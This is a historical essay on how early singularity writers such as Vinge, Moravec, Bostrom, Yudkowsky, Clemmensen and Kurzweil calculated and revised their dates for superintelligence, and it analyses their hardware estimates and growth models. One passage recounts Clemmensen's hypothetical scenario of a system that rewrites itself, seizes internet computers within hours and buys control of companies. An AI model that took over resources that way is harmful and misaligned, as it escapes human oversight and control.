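# How early singularity writers set dates for superintelligence, and how they revised or dropped them

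## Who was setting dates for the singularity, and what did a date mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future event in which people create minds more intelligent than their own, after which they can no longer foresee what happens. Mathematicians were already discussing something like it in the 1950s. In the 1990s a small circle of programmers, philosophers, scientists and science-fiction writers, most of whom kept in touch through internet mailing lists, began to set dates for it. Many were transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Those who thought people could and should bring about the singularity, and worked to do so, were known as singularitarians. Much of what they wrote concerned superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1997 as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically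 every field.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

The usual starting point is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence. He reasoned that these entities would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities in still less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

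Vinge chose the word "singularity" for the point at which existing models stop working. In 1998 he told his critics that he meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over, not that anything becomes infinite. He credited Stanislaw Ulam's report of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress and an approaching "singularity", though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. He also credited the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

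Vinge saw four routes to the event. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely easier than building pure artificial intelligence. His date therefore applies to any greater-than-human intelligence, including a sufficiently enhanced human being.

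Three of the four routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Mainly for that reason, Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The author Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Many later writers did not do this. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, kept the sentence almost word for word.

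Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen, and he described the symptoms that would point that way. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority put the largest machines of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If that second minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". He also expected the software to need many false starts, so thinking machines would probably arrive only after hardware had gone well past the human level.

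### The lists and the people

Members of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, argued over many of these dates on the Extropians mailing list during the 1990s. SL4, a mailing list about the singularity itself, was active in the 2000s. Writers also kept personal web pages, which they revised without notice and sometimes lost. One of the earliest dated singularity essays survives only because Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who had written a book about the singularity, which he called "the Spike", saved a copy. When its author lamented on SL4 in January 2002 that the text had disappeared, Broderick (2002) posted the April 1996 version in *Paths to the Singularity*.

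Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on data communications equipment, wrote the lost essay. In October 1997 he called himself the most radical of the singularity's believers because he had predicted in May 1996 that it would come within a decade. Yudkowsky (1997) playfully disputed this in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, claiming to have come across as even more radical.

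Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer, began publishing on the subject in his teens and wanted to build the first superintelligence himself. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power, and others built on his estimates. Bostrom brought the question into academic philosophy. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, reached by far the largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, ran his own projects to create general machine intelligence.

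Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which gave the group an organisation. The Institute's purpose was to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a person and redesigns itself repeatedly until it surpasses people. It later changed its purpose and its name, and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2006 it was also organising a public meeting with a Stanford University programme, according to a press release that Yudkowsky (2006) passed on to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*.

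### Four kinds of date

These writers used years in four different ways, often without marking the difference.

A forecast date is the year in which a writer expects the event to happen. The clearest example is from Clemmensen (2001), who restated his 1996 prediction in *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* as a singularity "no later than 2006", although this is a latest year. A target date is the year by which a writer wants and plans to make the event happen. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and in 1998 he explained that the year was a target and that he did not know when the singularity would come. A window is a range of years outside which the writer would be surprised to see the event, such as Vinge's 2005 to 2030. A hardware date is the year in which computers will match an estimate of the brain's processing power. In 1988 Moravec expected supercomputers to do this before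 2010.

Yudkowsky's dates alone show how easily the four can be confused. In 1996 he forecast a singularity in 2021. In 1998 his target was 2005, and he remarked that Vinge's window was exactly his own guess. In the list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson quotes an essay in which Yudkowsky had computers reaching human equivalence "at around 2035", five years after the end of that window. Yudkowsky meant 2035 as a pessimistic illustration, so the figures are less inconsistent than they look. It assumed that computers would keep doubling in speed at the old rate, and it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He also did not think he had to wait for the hardware. With computing power equal to a brain's and a "Manhattan Project", he thought he could produce a machine of superhuman scientific ability within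 five years, or in about ten with substantially less power.

If Yudkowsky's 2005 was a forecast, it had proved wrong by 1 January 2006, but if it was a target, his project missed a deadline. What he wrote at the time has to settle which it was, because a writer can let a forecast fail and later describe it as a target. Vinge gave a range, 2005 to 2030, which is far easier to hit than a single year. A critic who quotes only 2005, or an admirer who quotes only 2030, misrepresents it as a single date. Computers may reach the estimated speed on schedule while nobody knows what program to run on them, so a hardware date that comes true is little evidence for a forecast of superintelligence.

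People also repeated dates without saying who had proposed them. In January 2002 a member of the Extropians list wrote of the singularity coming "as predicted in 2006", as if it were a common prediction. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of only one person who had made it. In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Clemmensen (2002) acknowledged making the prediction, called the year arbitrary, and stood by it.

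Writers also dated different events. Kurzweil's book gives 2029 for human-level artificial intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his reasoning, the machines of the early 2030s will not yet have expanded human intelligence enough to count as the singularity, whereas by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Vinge's definition required only the creation of something smarter than a person, so his 2030 is closer in meaning to Kurzweil's 2029 than to his 2045. A blogger made that comparison in *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006) and noticed that relative dates hide delays. Thirteen years after Vinge wrote "within thirty years", strong AI was still forecast to be a little under twenty-five years away.

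### Hanson's discussion of 1998

In the summer of 1998 Hanson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, organized a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, reported that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words and that 13 had sent them. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* gives the full list of people he invited, which extended well beyond the mailing lists. He invited Good, Moravec, Clemmensen, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, of whom only Bostrom and Yudkowsky sent comments. He also invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. Vinge answered all 13 commenters in writing, and two weeks of open debate on the Extropians list began on 6 September. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has begun*, asked participants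 to offer evidence and analysis "rather than just declaring our beliefs".

Hanson soon decided that the dispute was about time. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might build superhuman machines at some point in the next billion years. Vinge expected such machines within a few decades and thought they would transform the world within a few years after that. The debate dealt mostly with the second of these timing claims, how quickly the world would change after the machines arrived.

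Hanson read Vinge's evolutionary analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors behind it. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that in the past century computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that there was probably a threshold, and that the world's computing power was still too small to have a noticeable effect. He expected it to overtake the combined power of human brains within a few decades. Hanson accepted the premise for the sake of argument and estimated that output would double perhaps every two years, which he was not sure was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he estimated from economic history that a shift to explosive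 growth was roughly a century and a half away, unless some new technology brought it on sooner. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but thought that going from there to something much smarter might take years, decades or even centuries.

Vinge wrote very little about dates in his replies. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues "for another few years", and that progress after it would be qualitatively harder to understand than past progress, but he gave no calendar year for either point. He wrote more about how the singularity might fail to occur. He imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why it was obviously never going to happen. The explanation he then found most likely was that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so every attempt at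 a very large system collapses. In the posts of Finney and colleagues, he ranked the outcomes he would bet on. He put a very abrupt takeoff first, followed by no singularity at all because people never learn to manage the complexity.

On 16 September Hanson gave up. He wrote that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but that these were not part of Vinge's concept of the singularity and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. This was harsh but had some basis, since a reader could accept everything Vinge defended in 1998 and still reject his range of 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky was willing to argue about speed at length, but he did not satisfy Hanson either. When Hanson asked whether anybody else on the list found Yudkowsky's opening post a persuasive technical analysis of timing, McCluskey replied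 in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that someone who had understood the request would have done more than say what his analysis did not consist of.

### The dates in overview

| Writer | Year of statement | Date given | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | More probable than not by 2000 | Forecast date |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Before 2010, for supercomputers | Hardware date |
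| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Window |
| Dan Clemmensen | 1996 | No later than 2006 | Forecast date |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | Forecast date |
| Nick Bostrom | 1997 | Within the first third of the 21st century | Forecast date |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1998 | 2005 | Target date |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1998 | 2005 to 2030 | Window |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Quoted by Hanson in 1998 | Around 2035 | Hardware date |
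| Hans Moravec | 1998 | 2040 for human-level AI, 2050 for intelligence far beyond it | Forecast dates |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 for human-level AI, 2045 for the singularity | Forecast dates |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | About 2016, given enough effort | Target date |

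## How were the dates calculated?

Most of these dates came from four kinds of calculation. Moravec and Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power and worked out when computers would match it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once computers did the research that makes computers faster. Clemmensen thought the world already had enough computers and lacked only the right program. Kurzweil fitted a curve to a century of falling computing prices and extended it to get his dates.

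### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that in 1978 his computer at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory needed hours to match the two views from a robot's stereo cameras, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. The laboratory's founder, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers needed only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec concluded that they were much too weak and tried to work out by how much.

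He set out his method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a part of the brain whose function scientists understand unusually well. It picks out edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for one comparable detection. Moravec therefore multiplied:

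100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gave him 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's speed. He put the processing speed of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the close match seemed to support the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have fitted the match just as well.

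The estimate had already grown a hundredfold. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described a first attempt in 1974, when he counted switching operations in the brain and got about 10^12 a second. For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he used the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the late 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. On the figures in his 1998 paper, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so the choice between them changes the answer by a factor of 100. (A factor of 1,000 would give 10^12 and not the 10^13 of 1988, so he must have used somewhat different numbers for the book.)

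Moravec's dates depended on the price of the machine he had in mind. In the 1970s he argued that a crash programme costing a few billion dollars could connect a million microprocessors and reach the goal in about ten years. By the end of that decade he was predicting that a supercomputer would reach it in about twenty years. In *Mind Children* he made both dates conditional on hardware continuing to improve at the same rate. A $10 million supercomputer would then have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. He later recalled this slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer in forty years.

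In the 1998 paper he again gave one date for supercomputers and another for cheap machines. He wrote that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors "a decade hence" would be more than powerful enough. But he did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to have the power before 2030. That date allows for somewhat slower growth than the annual doubling he thought was the current pace. He put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 million instructions a second, which is between 17 and 18 doublings short of 10^14. Doubling every year would close the gap by about 2016, and doubling every two years would close it by about 2033.

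In the preface to his new book, which he wrote a few months later, he predicted that $1,000 computers would reach "humanlike competence" in forty years, at about 2038. He foresaw four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting a decade, with minds comparable to a lizard's, a mouse's, a monkey's and a person's. He expected the first by 2010, which puts the fourth at about 2040. He got the even spacing by matching each animal's brain to the growth of computer power, and warned that the schedule was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

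These dates assume that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power", as Moravec (1998) wrote at the start of a chapter of the same book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. His best evidence was the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became enormously cheaper, but researchers responded by buying smaller ones, so the power available to a single AI program stayed at about one million instructions a second and progress was poor. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. Computer chess was an exception to the earlier slow progress. It improved steadily for forty years because large companies kept lending their best machines to it.

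This shows that weak hardware can hold AI back, but not that powerful hardware is enough to produce it. Moravec's figure amounts to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too little to simulate a real one. It assumes very efficient programs that reproduce the overall behaviour of thousand-neuron groups. Programmers could write such programs for the retina because they knew what the retina does. Nobody could yet do so for the parts of the brain that reason or plan, so a computer capable of 10^14 instructions a second could be built by the predicted date and still lack suitable software.

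### Bostrom's count of doublings

In a paper he wrote in 1997, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses each × 10^2 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom put the computing power needed to simulate every neuron individually at 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

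He then asked how long computers would take to get there. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, gave a doubling time of 18 months on the usual reading and 12 months on the most recent data. Plain arithmetic from that starting point gives these dates:

| Power needed | Doublings | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Bostrom's years |
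|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | Spring 2015 | End of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's upper pair of years is one to two years later than his rounded figure implies but fits the unrounded product almost exactly, so he probably calculated with the exact number and rounded it only in the text. His date of 2008 is about a year later than the arithmetic gives.

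A thousandfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power moves the date by only ten to fifteen years, because ten doublings cover it. The doubling time matters about as much, since it moves the date for the higher estimate by nearly nine years. According to the magazine Discover, the leading supercomputers went on to double in performance roughly every 14 months, which is within Bostrom's range. He noted in a 2005 postscript that one of them had passed the lower estimate.

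Bostrom acknowledged several weaknesses in his estimates. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012, and both of his upper dates fall later than that. His lower dates depend on researchers replacing blocks of a thousand neurons with something that takes much less computation. He pointed out that unless they could build such blocks separately, they would learn how only after somebody had built a human-equivalent AI. He also allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to machines as fast as the best supercomputers. Adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, which is close to the "first third of the next century" in his abstract.

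Bostrom estimated the software separately. He expected researchers to copy the basic principles of the brain, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscience would know enough about them in about fifteen years, by 2012. He was optimistic because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and better instruments were on the way. He also noted that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that the cortex seemed to be a flexible, general-purpose mechanism with little built into it at birth. When scientists replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with visual signals, it became sensitive to visual features.

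The argument depends most on this last point, and Bostrom described how it could fail. If each mental ability depends on its own complicated inborn wiring, built up over a very long period of evolution, neuroscientists would have to work out all of that wiring and not just a few rules. The hardware would then be ready before they finished. Bostrom had a trend line for his hardware dates but none for his fifteen-year figure, so the answer depended on the part of the calculation he could not do precisely.

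He gave no number for the final step, from human-level AI to superintelligence. He concluded that it would follow before long, because faster processors alone would produce a mind that works like a person's but much faster, AI systems could help design better ones, and one system could copy skills directly from another.

### Yudkowsky's halving series

Yudkowsky tried to put a figure on this last step. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity" to the Extropians list. In a list message of about the same date, Yudkowsky reduced the argument to a few lines. Computer power doubles every two years. If computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of work from the researchers' point of view. Researchers who run twice as fast finish that work in half the time, so each doubling takes half as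 long as the one before:

2 years + 1 year + 6 months + 3 months + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, computers would be about a thousand times faster, and only a day and a half of the four years would remain. At the end of the fourth year the formula gives infinite speed, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Quotations from the essay give two starting dates for the series. The version that Hanson quoted in September 1998 gives 2035. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a version that combines current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's power to find that "the numbers match in: 2021". The essay was revised at least once before Papworth quoted it, since a listing for Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, gives the date 27 May 2001. If Hanson quoted the original text, the 2021 date usually credited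 to 1996 came from a later revision. In both versions, the series can begin in the year that hardware matches the brain. Read literally, the singularity would follow up to four years later, in 2039 or 2025.

Members of the list objected to the argument at once. Hanson pointed out that smarter beings might not improve themselves faster, because the task could get harder faster than they got smarter. Yudkowsky replied that speed was enough, without extra intelligence. Hanson answered that computer power is not the same as smartness. Eugene Leitl, another member, doubted the doubling itself. He wrote that chips were already close to saturation, that memory access was hardly getting faster, and that progress came in jumps. He expected one jump from massively parallel machines and then a wait for nanotechnology.

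Two years later Hanson asked what was supposed to set the doubling time. If it was the total thinking power of humanity, computers should have been improving during the centuries when the population grew, and they were not. If it was the thinking power of hardware researchers, the doubling time should have shortened in proportion as the industry hired more of them. Hanson thought it had not, and he did not expect doubling their number the following year to halve it.

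Yudkowsky regarded the passage as an illustration. In his reply the same day, he accepted that nothing justified assuming that 18-month doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still held that any field with positive feedback tends to run to extremes, and that progress would stop following the human curve once machines could influence its speed.

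Other readers still took the series as a forecast. In August 2001 a list member, Charles Hixson, started it in March of that year with an 18-month doubling time, which gave a total of 36 months and a vertical curve in March 2004. Yudkowsky told him the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and could begin only when human-equivalent AI researchers existed. He thought the real process would then take a couple of weeks, because the AI would also improve its own software and take over more hardware.

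As Hixson's mistake shows, the series gives a length of time but no calendar date. Yudkowsky had to get the date from an estimate of the brain's computing power, with the same difficulties that Moravec and Bostrom faced, and from the assumption that brain-equivalent hardware would soon be doing useful research. The length of time depends on the premise that research effort turns into progress at a constant rate, however advanced the technology already is.

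Computer chess gives a reason to doubt that premise. A contributor to the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found an almost straight line, although computing capacity and the algorithms had both improved exponentially. This is partly due to the rating scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same amount, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Yudkowsky was still listing the unknowns in 2013, in *New report*, a summary of his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. They included how thinking faster compares with having more thinkers, and whether slow instruments and physical experiments would hold back a faster mind.

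### Clemmensen's missing program

McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient, but he attached no date to that view. Moravec recalled him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Clemmensen started from a similar view of hardware in "Paths to the Singularity", which survives in the copy Broderick saved, but he thought the missing piece was much more ordinary.

He defined intelligence as technical creativity and expected the singularity when a technological entity became modestly better at this than the most intelligent human. He thought one or more people working closely with a computer system could reach this point first, and that pure AI was not the likely route because it had major gaps to fill. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, and the computer would store, retrieve, calculate and display. This approach required no conceptual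 breakthrough in neuroscience or the study of the mind, and every part of it had immediate commercial uses.

Clemmensen wrote that "today's hardware probably suffices". He meant screens that would show a problem as a moving scene, as flight simulators did, and a joystick and microphone for the replies. "The software is the hard part," he added. He thought that once the combined system passed the threshold, it would rewrite its own programs and take over the computers on the internet within a few hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order new machine tools, which would take at most three weeks if a mind of only human ability were in charge. He thought its growth after that would be beyond human comprehension.

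The paper gives a detailed timetable for the weeks after the threshold but no year for the threshold itself, which it places only in the near future. The following month, Clemmensen forecast a singularity within ten years. No calculation in the paper leads to that forecast, which fits his later admission that the year was arbitrary.

He assumed that only ordinary programming remained. If so, the singularity could have come at almost any time, but otherwise there was no trend from which to estimate the delay. People had been using software to write better software for decades without runaway growth, so he also needed a threshold at which such growth would start, and he offered no way to measure how far away that threshold was. He listed decision-support software among the existing tools that people would have to improve first, and admitted that he did not know much about that field.

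Yudkowsky held a more careful version of the same view. In his reply to Hixson he wrote that any profitable business could already assemble enough hardware to start developing an AI, if its staff knew what they were doing, and that this had probably been true in 1995. People without that knowledge would probably need substantially more hardware than a human brain contains, because they would have to rely on something like blind evolution. On this view, the hardware required falls as understanding improves, so the year in which computers match the brain has no special importance.

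### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil examined the trend itself most closely. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he began with a simple model. The computing power that a given sum buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people learn more. Together, these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

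He then added the resources that society spends on computing, N, which also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N × V, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) e^(c₄t))

Here t is time and the other symbols are constants. In a double exponential the rate of growth itself grows. Kurzweil found this pattern in the historical data, in which computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by his own time. He fitted a curve to the number of calculations a second that $1,000 would buy, S:

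S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 calculations a second, enough to reproduce what each region does without simulating every connection. On his curve of computing power per dollar, $1,000 buys this capacity in about 2023, and one cent buys it in about 2037. In about 2049, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second, the capacity of ten billion brains. These dates are for hardware, and his forecast of human-level AI in 2029 allows six years after the 2023 date.

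Kurzweil also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a definite moment, as speed does in Yudkowsky's series. This happens whenever the growth rate of knowledge, W, is proportional to W raised to a power greater than one. He rejected such equations because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because the double exponential fitted the data.

His dates depend little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. He estimated that simulating every connection would take about 10^19 calculations a second, a thousand times the figure that gives 2023. Putting that number into his formula moves the year to about 2031, while Moravec's 10^14 gives about 2016. People who accept his curve but disagree about the brain by a factor of 100,000 therefore disagree about the date by only about fifteen years.

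The curve is a much bolder assumption. It requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, from a little over a year in 2000 to about eight months in 2049. Kurzweil's model explains why this might happen, but it assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially and that each advance in knowledge brings a proportional gain in computing power. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that Kurzweil's trends would continue unabated. By 2023, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data were two orders of magnitude below the curve.

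A small change in the assumed doubling time moves the later dates a long way. If the computing capacity that $1,000 buys starts at the curve's value for 2000 and doubles every 12 months, it matches one brain in 2022 and ten billion brains in 2055. If it doubles every 18 months, it reaches those levels in 2033 and 2083.

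## Why did the first revisions bring the date closer?

Charles Platt complained that AI was always thirty years away, but the best-documented revisions by singularity writers around 2000 brought the date closer. Yudkowsky in particular moved his date much closer. The earliest years anyone on the lists had named, 2005 and 2006, were still in the future, so no missed date had forced him to change his.

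In January 2001 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians a list of some opinions he had changed over the years. He now thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the singularity, and that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra effort. He had also moved his date for the singularity from 2025 to 2008.

### The thread of January 2001

Fehlinger (2001), a programmer who had been reading Yudkowsky's web pages since 1997, responded to the new date in *What's in store for 2008?* He recalled that the date had first been 2035, if he remembered correctly, then 2025, and was now 2008, which he could not see happening. He expected desktop computers in 2008 to run at about 10 gigahertz with gigabytes of memory, and thought that even all the world's computers combined would be too crude to compare with a brain. He hoped for new kinds of hardware, such as molecular or quantum computing, but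 doubted that anyone would be selling them by then. He asked whether Yudkowsky was counting on new hardware or a software breakthrough, and guessed software.

Yudkowsky answered the same day with four reasons. The main one was that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself. He had once pictured the singularity as a far-off day when all of humanity would network its computers and run software that drew on all its programming expertise. Now he thought he could do the job on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work as one.

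A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2000), in the strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*, had written that a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic level of funding. He wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies to build an industry around it. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete. He wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with fewer resources.

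Nobody else could check this. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer on the list, asked where she could find the write-up, the development plans, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down, drawn up an architecture, raised money or hired anyone. He pointed to successive drafts of his design paper as evidence that he was closer to a "first line of code" than two years before. The Institute still had to obtain tax-exempt status, develop the design far enough for engineers to start, and find the money and the engineers. Atkins thought that a project due to deliver such a result in "a mere 7 years" should already be sharing working plans. Her objection seems fair, because a designer's confidence that he has seen the solution is some evidence that one exists but little evidence of how long the remaining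 work will take.

### Less computing power

Yudkowsky's next reason concerned hardware. Neurons work at only about 200 cycles a second, so the brain cannot get through a long chain of steps quickly. He thought it used most of its parallel capacity to do in one neural step what a computer would do as a sequence of steps. A spreadsheet, he wrote, would also need massive parallel power to run on a 200-hertz processor. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He told Samantha Atkins the next day that the old estimate had been 10^17 operations a second, which he had expected computers to reach in 2025. That made the new one 10^13 to 10^14.

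Yudkowsky did not publish a calculation of what this did to the date, but it is easy to reconstruct one. With computing power doubling every 18 months:

1,000 times less: 10 doublings × 1.5 years = 15 years earlier, or 2010

10,000 times less: 13.3 doublings × 1.5 years = 20 years earlier, or 2005

The whole move from 2025 to 2008 is 17 years, which corresponds to a factor of about 2,600 and falls inside his range. On this reconstruction the argument about neurons could account for the entire revision without help from the other three reasons. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

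| Doubling time | 1,000 times less power | 10,000 times less power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2015 | 2012 |
| 18 months | 2010 | 2005 |
| 24 months | 2005 | 1998 |

With the two-year doubling that Yudkowsky had used in his halving series, the machines might already have been fast enough when he wrote.

The spreadsheet comparison holds for serial tasks. The 2-gigahertz chips due at the end of 2001 would run ten million times faster than a neuron, so they would not need to spread such a task over thousands of units. But much of the brain's work is parallel. The retina in Moravec's estimate handles a million points of an image at once, and a computer has to process every one of them however fast its clock is. Yudkowsky did not estimate how much of the brain's work is serial and how much is parallel, so he gave no basis for choosing three or four orders of magnitude over one or six. His new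 range does fall between Moravec's 1988 and 1998 figures for the whole brain, which makes it respectable, though Moravec used a different method.

When Samantha Atkins asked for a write-up, evidence and "hopefully some peer-review", Yudkowsky answered that he was not making a career out of the argument, just as he had not made one out of the 10^17 estimate. He said he had to pick the argument that seemed best and make his best guess, whether or not it had been reviewed. Atkins replied that he was betting his strategy on such arguments, and that with stakes this high, many competent people should examine them first.

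Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, defended the 2008 date on hardware alone. He expected chip speeds to double four to five times between the end of 2001 and 2008, reaching about 20 gigahertz rather than Fehlinger's 10. Four doublings from 2 gigahertz would give 32. He also thought some form of molecular electronics was almost certain by then, and concluded that computing power was "not going to be a problem for Singularity in 2008". Even if he was right, the software still had to be written, and only Yudkowsky claimed to know how to write it.

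### An older source for 2008

The reconstruction fits the numbers, but an earlier message makes it doubtful that events happened that way. In October 1997 Yudkowsky had already told Clemmensen that 2008 was the most probable year, a date he had reached by what he called his oddest calculating method yet. He figured that between 1980 and 1995 the estimated date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year earlier for each year that passed. If that continued after 1995, the 25-year gap between the calendar and the estimate would shrink by two years each year and close after about twelve and a half years, at the end of 2007 or, as he put it, 2008.

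He did not say whose estimates these were. The method also depends on forecasters continuing to revise in the same direction, at the same speed, until the event happens, and there is no stated reason why machines should follow the forecasts. Yudkowsky found it "strangely compelling", and said this was perhaps because it sounded "so meta". In the same message he wrote that the web was already more than powerful enough to "wake up" if people knew how to program it. So he did not think hardware was the obstacle in 1997 either, and a lower estimate of the brain's power could hardly have first led him to 2008. By 2001 he seems to have been giving better reasons for a year that he had favoured, at least at times, for more than three years.

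The 1997 message also gives 2025 as the year by which the singularity would certainly have occurred. He held both dates at once, 2008 as the most likely and 2025 as the latest. His later "move" from 2025 to 2008 may therefore be partly a change in which date he quoted.

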